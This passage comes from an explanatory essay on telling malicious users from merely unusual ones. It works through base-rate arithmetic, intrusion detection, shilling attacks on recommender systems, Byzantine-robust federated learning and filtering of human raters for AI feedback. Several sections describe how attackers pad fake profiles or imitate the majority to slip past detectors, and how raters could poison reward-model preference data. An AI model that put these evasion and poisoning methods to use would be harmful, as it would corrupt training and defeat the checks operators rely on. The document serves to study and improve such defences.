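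The invented detector would also be more precise if the base rate were higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict misbehaviour by AI models, cites research estimating that roughly 8% of queries to deployed chatbots are malicious. If 8% of users were malicious, a likelihood ratio of 23 would give a precision of about 67%. But the share of users who are malicious could be much lower than the share of queries, because one determined person can send hundreds. A company that confuses the two could greatly overestimate how likely a flagged user is to be malicious.

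Now suppose the malicious users learn to look like the majority, so the detector flags only 0.5% of them. It catches five and still flags 12,895 innocent people. Precision falls to about 0.04%, which is worse than drawing names at random, as 12,900 random names would include about 13 malicious users. The likelihood ratio is now 0.39, so a flag is weak evidence of innocence. The ratio is below 1 because the innocent users include the minority, whom the detector flags more often than malicious users who look like the majority.

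### Adding a conduct signal

Suppose the service also has a conduct signal, such as software that looks for requests to impersonate a bank. It flags 50% of malicious users and 0.1% of innocent ones, regardless of how rare their profiles are. Used alone, it flags 500 malicious and 999 innocent users, for a precision of 33%.

If the service flags only users who have both the conduct signal and a rare profile, the likelihood ratios multiply. The conduct signal's ratio of 500 and the rare profile's ratio of about 23 give a combined ratio of about 11,600, which turns odds of 1 to 999 that a user is malicious into nearly 12 to 1. The rule flags 150 malicious users and about 13 innocent ones, so its precision is 92%. It also misses 85% of the malicious users, including 350 whom the conduct signal alone would have caught.

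About eight of the 13 innocent people flagged belong to the minority, which is again 62%. With the conduct signal alone it would be 2%, the same as the minority's share of the population. But the combined rule also lowers an innocent minority member's chance of being flagged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, and everyone else's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200,000. Both groups are wrongly flagged less often, but the minority is now wrongly flagged at 80 times the rate of other innocent users. People may reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement.

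These figures depend on the signals being independent among malicious users and among innocent ones. Suppose the conduct software was built using few letters from the minority and mistakes their formal, deferential style for impersonation of authority. It still flags 999 innocent users, but 400 of them now belong to the minority. Its precision on its own is still 33%, so a routine test might not reveal the problem. But the combined rule now flags about 163 innocent people instead of 13, nearly all from the minority, and its precision is 48%.

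| Rule | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision | Minority's share of innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare profile | 300 | 12,895 | 2.3% | 62% |
| Rare profile, when malicious users imitate the majority | 5 | 12,895 | 0.04% | 62% |
| Conduct signal | 500 | 999 | 33% | 2% |
| Both, if independent | 150 | 13 | 92% | 62% |
| Both, if the conduct software misreads the minority | 150 | 163 | 48% | 98% |

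In the extreme case, every innocent user who sets off the conduct signal also has a rare profile. The combined rule would then flag 150 malicious users and all 999 innocent ones, and its precision would be 13%, lower than that of the conduct signal alone. So adding rarity raises precision only if, among users who set off the conduct signal, the malicious ones are more likely than the innocent ones to have rare profiles.

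A correlation between strange profiles and blatant requests among malicious users can help detection. If careless offenders tend to show both, more than 150 of them will meet both conditions, while careful offenders will meet neither.

The signals probably overlap somewhat, because a check meant to examine conduct may also react to oddity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models on computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. Several models were good at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that they were reacting to unusual names and high volumes of activity. If the assistant's company used such a model to review people with rare profiles, it might be counting rarity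 twice.

### From abnormal to malicious in computer security

Computer security researchers have argued since 1987 about when rare behavior is evidence of bad intent. Denning's premise was that intruders behave abnormally, but it did not address how often legitimate users do too. According to Gates and Taylor, she left open whether anyone could distinguish anomalies caused by intruders from other anomalies, and whether the approach would find most intrusions. They complained that 19 years later researchers still had not tried to answer either question.

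In Bayes' rule, the claim that attacks are abnormal is about the detection rate, and the claim that they are rare is about the base rate. Gates and Taylor reject the reverse claim, that abnormal activity is malicious, which is about precision, the share of abnormal activity that is malicious. A 1990 study of one university department's network traced the anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project.

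*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a numerical example of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. In a hypothetical small office, computers write a million log records a day, and two intrusions each leave traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion.

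Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which most people would call excellent, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson thought that operators would start ignoring a system long before that point, probably by the time half its alarms were false. His evidence came from power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this in computer security.

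He then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some signature-based systems came close to meeting the requirement. He had little evidence, with only one usable study of anomaly detectors, and he assumed the attack frequencies. He also wrote that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they could.

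Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson discuss the difference between abnormal and malicious activity in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which examines why machine learning had worked well for tasks such as product recommendation but poorly for finding network intruders. One of their explanations is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding new kinds of things. Another is what they call the semantic gap. A detector identifies activity that differs from the usual pattern, but the person running the network needs to know what the activity means and whether it breaks the site's rules. Measuring rarity more accurately does not close this gap, because the missing information, which is again *p*(*x* | malicious) in Bayes' rule, is about the rules and the attackers.

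### Using rarity to order the queue

Defenders of outlier detection can accept all of this and still argue that a weak signal helps staff decide which cases to review first. In the million-user example, staff who review 1,000 accounts at random will find one malicious user on average, compared with about 23 if they review 1,000 accounts from the detector's list.

Reviewing rare profiles first also helps when a conduct signal is available, at least if the two signals are independent. Of the 1,499 users who set off the conduct signal, 163 also have rare profiles. If staff have time for only 163 reviews, choosing users at random from the 1,499 will find 54 malicious users, whereas starting with the rare profiles will find 150. With time for 1,000 reviews, random selection will find 334 and starting with the rare profiles will find 369. With time for all 1,499, the order doesn't change how many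 they find. Rarity is therefore most useful when reviewers are very short of time. Unlike the rule that requires both signals, ordering the queue does not exempt anyone for having ordinary tastes.

But if malicious users imitate the majority, putting rare profiles first makes the results worse. Only about 16% of the users with both signals would be malicious, compared with 33% of everyone who set off the conduct signal. The company would need to check from time to time which situation it was in, for instance by reviewing some cases in random order.

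Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested the value of weak signals in a simulation of a large technology company, with 26 types of attack and about 415,000 logged events a day. The study measured the share of attacks each method found with at most ten false positives a day. Comparing people and machines with their own past behaviour found 7% of attacks, and Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, found 3%. Rules about specific conduct, adjusted to ignore known harmless cases, found 52%. Adding the behavioural signals to those rules raised this to 63%, and then passing suspicion between linked accounts and machines raised it to 71%.

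The best methods combine signals with the noisy-OR formula. If a user's current risk is *r* and a new signal has weight *w*, the updated risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), so two signals of weight 0.4 give a risk of 0.64. Signals that fire often get a smaller weight, so one that harmless activity sets off all day adds little to the risk. This discount depends on how rare the signal is, not how unusual the user is. With untuned rules, it raised the share of attacks found within the limit from 10% to 49%.

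The discount makes attacks harder to detect when innocent users behave in varied ways. One signal in the simulation was a program that nobody had run before. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the combined method's detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An AI service with millions of users will constantly see new kinds of harmless preferences, so the novelty of a request would probably become a similarly weak signal of misuse.

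These methods performed much worse on real data. In authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team had staged attacks, the signals for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, because millions of legitimate logins also involved a person using a machine for the first time. Canale found the staged attacks within the limit only once. He describes the simulation's positive results as best cases, because the simulation recorded every event and every link between accounts, while these logs came from a single source.

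The company could also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too expensive when few users are hackers, but that ignoring alarms makes the system pointless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting helps if later observations contain new information. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 23, would raise the probability of malice in the million-user example from 2.3% to about 35%. But repeated flags for the same rare taste are not independent. The believer will like the same old-fashioned drafts next week, so from a second flag the company would learn only that her preferences have not changed. New evidence would have to come from something else, such as what she asks the assistant to write.

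*From Noise to Signal* (2026), which considers both rule-based and statistical monitoring of security logs, reaches a compatible view. Attackers who work slowly or imitate normal behaviour may do nothing that stands out in any single event, so the evidence may lie in the timing, repetition and context of several events together. A fraudster who asks for one firm letter from a bank looks like a bank employee. He looks much less like one if he asks for forty, each naming a different bank, even if he always picks the popular draft.

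## Did hunting for outliers work in recommender systems and shared training?

Shopping and film sites had to tell malicious users from unusual ones long before AI writing assistants existed. Many of these sites choose what to show a customer by collaborative filtering. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (Kreutz and Schenkel, 2022) describes this method as finding likely items through the preferences of similar users. If Ana and Ben have rated thirty films similarly and Ben loves another one, the site suggests it to Ana. The site can do this without any information about the films themselves. But the method works only if Ben is a real customer, which the site can't assume because anyone can open an account.

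In shilling, someone creates accounts with false ratings to promote or sink a product. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) describes the usual method. The fake account gives the target item the highest rating (a push attack) or the lowest (a nuke attack), and rates some other items as filler. In an "average attack", each filler rating is close to that item's average. In a "bandwagon attack", the account also gives extreme ratings to some popular items.

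Filler ratings hide a fake account and also give it influence, because collaborative filtering passes on a user's opinions mainly to people who resemble that user. Attackers therefore have a commercial reason to look like ordinary customers. Their profiles are not spread evenly over all possible tastes, although many outlier detectors rely on the implicit assumption that they are.

"Gray sheep" are genuine users who do not consistently agree with any group. One might love slapstick and long Hungarian dramas but dislike most other films. The site already gives these users poor recommendations because it can't find others with similar tastes. If it also treats disagreement as a sign of fraud, it may flag them.

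### Measuring disagreement

Rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA, is one of twelve measures of rating behaviour that Yang uses to look for fake accounts:

RDMA = (1/*N*) × Σ |*r*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / *n*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of items the user has rated, *r*ᵢ is the user's rating of item *i*, *m*ᵢ is that item's average rating, and *n*ᵢ is the number of people who have rated it. The score measures how far the user's ratings are from the average, giving more weight to disagreements about items that few people have rated. This makes sense for catching fakes, since five false ratings can greatly change the average of a film with 20 ratings but hardly affect one with 20,000. However, it also tends to give higher scores to people who watch obscure films.

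The accounts below are invented. Popular films have 1,000 ratings each, lesser-known films have 50, and the obscure films and the attacker's target have 20.

| Account | What it rated | RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Popular films, each 0.8 stars from the average | 0.0008 |
| Gray sheep | Popular films, each 2.5 stars from the average | 0.0025 |
| Silent-film fan | Obscure films, each 1 star from the average | 0.0500 |
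| Crude fake | Three lesser-known films, each 0.8 stars from the average, and the target, 3 stars too high | 0.0495 |
| Padded fake | 99 popular films, each 0.8 stars from the average, and the target, 3 stars too high | 0.0023 |

The silent-film fan has fairly mild opinions but gets the highest score. A site that set its cut-off low enough to catch the padded fake would also flag the fan and the gray sheep. Yang describes choosing a fake profile's filler from the most popular items as a simple and effective way to disguise an average attack.

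*Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) reviews a series of detectors that combined several such measures. One failed to detect fakes that rated only a few items, and a group of others mistook many genuine profiles for attacks. Yang focuses on "grey" attacks (unrelated to gray sheep), in which the fake account gives its target four stars instead of five, which makes the account much less suspicious.

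### Accounts that are too alike

An attacker who needs hundreds of accounts will probably generate them all the same way, so they will resemble each other. According to Yang, Mehta and colleagues used these similarities in 2007 to separate fake profiles from genuine ones. Their techniques summarised a large table of ratings as a few underlying patterns.

One way to measure such similarity is correlation, which is 1 when two users' marks rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Forty new accounts that all have correlations of 0.9 with each other are worth investigating, even if each has an unremarkable RDMA.

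A detector that looked for such groups would make different mistakes from one that looked for rare profiles. If it flagged only tight groups of near-identical accounts, it would not flag gray sheep. But it might flag a film society whose forty members rate the same film every Thursday, or the writing assistant's fifty believers if enough of them like the same drafts.

According to Yang, the methods of Mehta and colleagues worked against various kinds of attack but did worse when attackers disguised their profiles. The methods also needed the number of fake profiles in advance, which the operator of a real site seldom knows. If an operator tells the software to find 100 fakes and there are only 20, at least 80 of the accounts it returns will belong to real people.

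### Grouping users before looking for fraud

Another approach is to compare each user with similar users instead of with the whole population. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* does this while the system is still learning what people like:

1. The software starts with every pair of users linked, as if they all had the same tastes.
2. It estimates each user's preferences from responses to recommendations, giving less weight to responses about which it is very uncertain. This cautious estimate limits the influence of false responses.
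3. When two users' cautious estimates differ by more than a threshold, it cuts the link between them. Users who are still linked, directly or through others, form a group.
4. It makes another estimate for each user in which every response counts in full. If this is too far from the cautious estimate for the user's group, it flags the user.

A corrupted user's false responses should distort the full-weight estimate much more than the group's estimate. This could be an improvement for a minority with shared tastes. If the fifty believers form a group, the software compares the believer with the other forty-nine, and she does not stand out.

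The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random corrupted user above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. After a million recommendations, the method scored 0.85 on MovieLens film ratings, 0.84 on Amazon reviews and 0.628 on Yelp reviews. A simpler detector that used the same groups but only the cautious estimates scored about 0.5 on all three.

The method also needs a lot of data. A million recommendations across 1,000 MovieLens users is about 1,000 per user. At 200,000 recommendations, the method scored 0.65 on MovieLens and 0.452, slightly worse than guessing, on Yelp.

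The main results give no false positive rate, and AUC alone does not show how many honest users a site would flag. The rate can be roughly estimated by assuming that honest and corrupted users' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. At an AUC of 0.85, a cut-off that catches half of the corrupted users would then also flag about 7% of the honest ones. With 100 corrupted and 900 honest users, as in the MovieLens test, that would be 50 correct flags and about 64 wrong ones.

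Even these results come from attacks that the researchers simulated on all three datasets by reversing the corrupted users' responses during the first 20,000 rounds. On Amazon, they treated reviewers who got less than 20% "helpful" votes from readers as corrupted, and those who got more than 80% as normal. A reviewer whom few readers find helpful may be a fraud, but may also just have unpopular opinions, so some of the "corrupted" users may have been gray sheep.

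The paper also proves that, once the software has learned the groups, anyone it flags is very probably corrupted. But the proof assumes that all members of a group have exactly the same preferences and that the groups differ by some minimum amount. Gray sheep don't fit these assumptions. A very unusual user may end up in a group of one and escape suspicion, because the software is comparing two estimates of the same person. A moderately unusual user may stay linked to a group, and because the threshold for a flag shrinks as data accumulate, the software could eventually count that user's honest disagreement as corruption.

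### Malicious users with ordinary ratings

*Detect Professional Malicious User with Metric Learning in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes people who use bad feedback to extort money from online shops. Someone who left only low ratings and harsh reviews would soon look abnormal. A professional therefore gives five stars with a damning review, which still puts off shoppers, or a low rating with a kind review, which looks like an accidental click. In the paper's example, one such user's ratings have the same distribution as a normal customer's, so an outlier detector that checks this distribution cannot tell the two apart.

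Their own detector looks for users whose star ratings persistently disagree with the mood of their reviews. This is closer to a conduct signal, because people with rare but sincere tastes have no particular reason to contradict themselves. The detector might still wrongly flag sarcastic reviewers and people whose dialect the software misreads.

Recent fake profiles can escape even a leading detector, and attackers may not need many of them. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticeably affected recommendations with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of a platform's users. At that base rate, a detector that caught half of the fakes and flagged 7% of honest users would flag about 280 honest users for every fake it caught.

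### Training one model on many participants' data

The same conflict arises in federated learning, which lets phones, companies or hospitals train one model together without pooling their data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic cycle. A central server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it on its own data and sends back only the updated model. The server then averages these updates, giving more weight to participants with more data.

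A single participant can ruin an average by sending a wildly false update. Researchers call participants "Byzantine" if they might send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that the usual defence is to replace the average with a rule that filters out outliers.

One such rule is the trimmed mean. For each number in the model, the server discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest proposed changes and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of bad participants it aims to withstand. Another rule, Krum, scores each update by summing its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of participants, and uses only the update with the lowest score.

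Suppose six hospitals train a model, and *f* is 1. Hospitals A to D have similar patients. E is honest but serves a small population with an unusual form of the disease, and F is malicious. The table shows each hospital's proposed change to one number in the model.

| Hospital | Proposed change | Trimmed mean | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Keeps | 0.29 |
| B | 1.0 | Keeps | 0.09 |
| C | 1.1 | Keeps | 0.11 |
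| D | 1.2 | Keeps | 0.21 |
| E (honest, unusual patients) | 3.0 | Discards | 10.85 |
| F (malicious) | −5.0 | Discards | 106.85 |

The plain average of all six hospitals is 0.35, mostly because of F, while the five honest hospitals average 1.42. The trimmed mean is 1.025 and Krum selects B's value of 1.0. Both rules stop the attack, but the resulting model fits the patients of A to D and not those of E.

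Now suppose that F sends 0.9 instead. The trimmed mean discards the honest updates from A (0.8) and E (3.0) and keeps F's. The server would discard E's update even if F were honest, because it discards the highest and lowest updates in every round.

The mathematics shows why differences between honest participants are a problem. Allouah and colleagues call a rule robust if its squared error is at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest participants all agree, the rule must give exactly the right answer, but the more they differ, the weaker the guarantee. For rules such as the trimmed mean, the bound on the final model's error includes a part that does not shrink however many rounds the server runs. It is proportional to:

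(*b*/*n*) × (*σ*²/*K* + *ζ*²)

Here *b*/*n* is the share of bad participants that the rule tolerates in a round, *σ*² is the random noise in each honest participant's training, *K* is the number of training steps between averages, and *ζ*² measures how much the honest participants' data differ. Increasing *K* reduces the effect of the noise but not the effect of *ζ*². An attacker can pass off malicious contributions as honest differences, and a rule that ignores those differences loses real information.

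Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) go further in *FedCLEAN*, writing that existing defences are ineffective in real applications because they assume that all participants' data come from the same distribution. This is probably too sweeping, since Allouah and colleagues' analysis allows for differences between participants, up to a limit.

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the risk to minorities in a short impact statement. They write that filtering "may inadvertently discard minority perspectives that deviate significantly from the norm", and call the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental. They did not measure the risk, but others have found signs of it. Malkani's *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) reports that Touat and Bouchenak observed demographic unfairness when they used robust rules on standard tabular datasets. *Can Private Machine Learning Be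 Fair?* (2025) reports that three methods of robust training can introduce unfairness.

### Who paid among the hospitals

Malkani examined who is harmed when only a few hospitals train a model together. The study used three datasets, covering heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. It compared eight ways of combining updates over 54,214 training runs, including runs where every participant was honest but the server still used a defence.

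In the heart data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients, or 6% of the total, and sent the most atypical updates. With no attacker present, the trimmed mean gave it about half of an equal share of influence. With four participants and *f* set to 1, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, which is the middle value for each number in the updates.

Losing influence does not always mean getting a worse model. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% under plain averaging to 69.8% under the median, and average accuracy rose too. The result changed when the median also weighted hospitals by their number of patients. The Swiss hospital then had no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging.

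In the skin data, the atypical updates came from the largest centre, which had 53% of the training images. The smaller centres' updates were closer to the consensus. The geometric median, a related rule that treats each update as a whole, reduced the largest centre's influence to 43% of an equal share. Accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. These rules counted each centre equally regardless of size, so a centre with most of the patients could still be an outlier. The defence therefore reduced the influence of unusual participants but did not always harm small ones.

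Weighting the votes by number of images caused the reverse problem. The largest centre had more than half of the total weight, so the weighted median was always equal to its update, and the other five centres had no influence. At one of them, accuracy fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1%. The five could have left without losing more than 0.7 points. When the largest centre attacked, overall accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

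Robust rules reduced the damage from attacks in two of the three datasets. With one attacker, plain averaging lost an average of 8.8 points on the breast cancer data, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On the skin data, also with one attacker, plain averaging lost an average of 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. On the heart data, unweighted robust rules were about as accurate as plain averaging.

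One attack on the heart data shows that a defence can create the harm it is meant to prevent. The attacker sent an update just one standard deviation from the honest average. This barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the median. A false update near the middle can shift the median even though it hardly moves the average.

Malkani also trained models with one hospital left out, which gives an idea of how much a wrongful exclusion would reduce accuracy. Under one rule, leaving out the Hungarian hospital lowered accuracy on its own patients by 34.4 points. Under the median rule, leaving out the Cleveland hospital lowered accuracy for the remaining hospitals by 19.1 points. When Cleveland stayed in and attacked, the attack itself did essentially no further damage.

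These findings come from small groups of hospitals and simple models, so they may not carry over to millions of phones. The breast cancer test data include only 32 deaths, so the regional breast cancer figures are noisy. The findings are still useful because direct measurements of who gains and loses from outlier removal are scarce.

### Remedies

A server can limit unusual updates instead of discarding them. Centered clipping moves any update that is too far from a reference point to within a set distance of it. In the six-hospital example, with a reference of 1.0 and a maximum distance of 0.5, the server would count E's 3.0 as 1.5 and F's −5.0 as 0.5. E would still move the model towards its own patients, but no further than F could move it the other way.

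Malkani found that centered clipping worked well. With no attackers and equal votes, it was within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the breast cancer and skin data, and 2.5 points better on the heart data. The Swiss hospital had 64% of an equal share of influence, compared with 49% under the median. When the largest participant attacked, the damage beyond the loss of its honest data was at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data. On the breast cancer data it was 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median, so a method that keeps more of every update can also keep more of the attacker's.

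Karimireddy and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to sort participants into random groups, average the updates within each group, and apply the robust rule to those averages. Averages of honest updates differ from each other less than the individual updates do, so an unusual participant is less likely to stand out. But this requires many participants. Six hospitals make only three pairs, and in the example above, E's pair has either the highest or the lowest average however the server forms the pairs, so the median of the three averages excludes E's update.

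*FedTilt* (2025) changes the training objective so that a single setting can reduce the influence of outlying data points. In a demonstration with two participants, both reached similar, high accuracy, and the outliers did not affect the result. However, the experimenters created the outliers by making one class of data highly variable for both participants. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can ignore noise, but not that it would protect a participant whose rare data are correct. *RAB2-DEF* (2024) aims to resist attacks without penalising honest participants who have poor-quality data, another group that defences can treat unfairly.

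Malkani also recommends tracking accuracy at each hospital separately, because pooled averages hid both the largest skin centre's control and the damage from the subtle attack on the heart data. This is easy with six hospitals, but a service that trains on millions of phones would first have to decide which users to group together, and it might know very little about them.

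## Can dishonest raters be told apart from dissenting ones?

AI developers pay people to compare a model's answers or to label text as harmful, and they train models on the results. Some of these raters, whom researchers call spammers, click without reading because faster work earns more money. Others may be malicious. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training on human feedback at scale takes many evaluators, and that one of them could deliberately slip in harmful examples.

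Developers screen their raters, often by looking for unusual answers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening people by how they label is still common, even though other checks exist. In a recent example, *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labelled each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit, and the researchers noticed that several prolific workers were not reading the posts. They flagged as "malicious" any worker who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. After they removed those workers and collected new labels, a measure of agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another.

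The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the removed workers were careless, because removing the people who disagree most nearly always raises it. The cut-off was lenient. A worker choosing at random among "pro", "anti" and "neither" would agree with the majority about a third of the time. But most posts were "neither", so a worker who always chose it would have passed easily, while one who sincerely saw a pro-Brexit slant in most posts might have failed.

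### Questions without an answer key

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no gold standard, so even a person checking by hand cannot reliably tell a falsified comparison from an unusual taste. If raters were labelling photographs of cats, a developer could include some pictures it had already checked and see who got them wrong, but it can't do this when raters are choosing the better of two answers.

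Honest disagreement is also common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: poor task design or poor work, ambiguous text, and differences in the raters' perspectives. A low agreement score could result from any of them.

One way to tell dishonest raters from dissenting ones is to ask raters why they disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements and decided whether each came from a mistake, compatible answers, or different readings of the comment. Before this review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Correcting the mistakes and accepting compatible answers raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements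 were subjective, and the raters still accepted each other's readings as valid. However, the method depends on honest raters, because a spammer could defend every answer.

### How filters score a rater

Suppose the writing assistant's company hires raters to label 100 drafts as "fine" or "disrespectful". The majority labels 20 disrespectful. One rater, who belongs to the believer's religious community, also objects to 30 drafts that address older people by their first names.

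| Rater | Drafts called disrespectful | Agreement with the majority | MACE competence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical careful rater | 20 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Member of the believer's community | 50 | 70% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Clicks at random | 50 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always presses "fine" | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that removed the two raters with the lowest agreement would remove the believer and keep someone who never read a draft. Entropy measures how varied a rater's answers are. It is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 1 bit for someone who uses two answers equally often. Entropy can identify the person who always presses "fine" but cannot separate the believer from the random clicker.

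MACE, or multi-annotator competence estimation, is a statistical model of how raters behave. It assumes that each rater sometimes gives the true answer and sometimes answers out of habit:

*P*(rater answers *a*) = *θ* × [1 if *a* is the true answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − *θ*) × *ζ*(*a*)

Here *θ* is the rater's competence, and *ζ*(*a*) is how often the rater picks *a* when answering out of habit. MACE estimates the true answers and everyone's competence together, using only the labels. The table instead takes the majority's answers as true, so with two possible answers, competence is 1 minus the sum of the rater's two error rates. The believer called 30 of the 80 "fine" drafts disrespectful, an error rate of 0.375, and made no errors on the other 20, so she scores 0.63. That score describes a good rater who answers "disrespectful" without reading about three-eighths of the time. The description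 is wrong, but her score is still far above the spammers'. If she had also called ten of the majority's "disrespectful" drafts fine, her score would have fallen to 0.13.

CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures, which are how closely the rater's answers match those of each of the other raters and how closely they match everyone else's combined answers. Disagreement counts for less on items where people disagree a lot. Matching a highly scored rater counts for more, so the method recalculates all the scores until they settle.

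The simplest of the three methods uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. Each rater's score is their average kappa with all the other raters.

### A test with known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues tested all three methods on data where someone had already identified the spammers by other means. Such data are scarce because researchers usually discard spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 datasets the team considered were usable.

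For one dataset, DICES-350, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 raters in the United States judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and marked 19 of the raters as low quality. The other dataset was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of such work, and 40 of the workers were spammers.

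The researchers ranked the raters by each method, removed the lowest-scoring few, and then removed more and more. They also tried removing people at random. At each step they measured:

- the share of raters whom the method had correctly classified as spammers or non-spammers;
- how varied the remaining answers were, using their standard deviation and entropy;
- how far the remaining raters' average answer to each question was from the average of the non-spammers;
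- how far the whole distribution of answers had moved from the non-spammers' distribution.

Treating everyone as honest classifies about 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey workers correctly. A filter can beat this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no method did so at any cut-off, so at least half of the people each one removed were honest. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They were most accurate when they removed 2–4%, or about two to five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody as it removed more raters.

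Filtering also changed the opinions in the data. On the survey, removing up to 5% of workers hardly affected the average answers, but beyond that the error grew with all three methods. On DICES, CrowdTruth moved the averages away from those of the non-spammers faster than the other methods did, and it reduced the variety of answers most. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters is best, although 15% and 19% of the raters in their datasets were spammers.

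The filters did badly because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few spammers who stood out gave unusually fixed answers, but the filters work best on random ones. All three methods were good at finding simulated spammers who clicked at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found them all on DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked perfectly competent. The same would happen in the table above if the majority had called all 100 drafts "fine".

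The finding about fixed answers follows partly from how the spammers were identified. Aroyo and colleagues had looked for people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label, so some of the known spammers had fixed answers by definition. A spammer who varied his answers and took his time would probably have counted as honest. Some people labeled as spammers may also have been honest, since none had admitted to spamming. The finding that most spammers look ordinary is less open to the objection about fixed answers, because the spammer labels also drew on other information. But we can't tell from two datasets how often it holds elsewhere, and Fleisig and colleagues call for tests in other languages and on questions that are more or less subjective.

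They also suggest using how long raters spend on a task, how often earlier employers accepted their work, and test questions with unambiguous answers. These signals still produce some false alarms, because honest people sometimes fail attention checks.

### Giving each group its own right answer

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption of MACE by letting each group of raters have its own true answer to each item. As in MACE, a rater either answers properly, which here means giving the group's answer, or answers out of habit. If the believer and four other members of her community all object to the same drafts, NUTMEG infers that the community finds those drafts disrespectful, and her competence score rises to nearly 1. A member who clicks at random still scores badly because he disagrees with his own community as well.

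A test of NUTMEG used 150 simulated raters, about 20% of whom belonged to a minority. Each of 500 items had two possible labels and received five ratings. The simulations varied how often the two groups disagreed and how often raters spammed (up to a quarter of the time). NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The more often the groups disagreed, the less accurately MACE and four other methods recovered the minority's opinions. NUTMEG recovered both groups' opinions well, though the minority's somewhat less accurately.

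Learning the opinions of a smaller group takes many more ratings per item. NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions with five ratings per item when the minority made up 30% of raters, but it needed more than 15 when the minority made up 10%. This is mostly because five raters drawn at random will include nobody from a 10% minority on about 59% of items. The believer's community makes up 0.5% of the assistant's users, and at that share of raters the figure is over 97%. A developer who wants to know what such a small community thinks has to assign its members to items deliberately.

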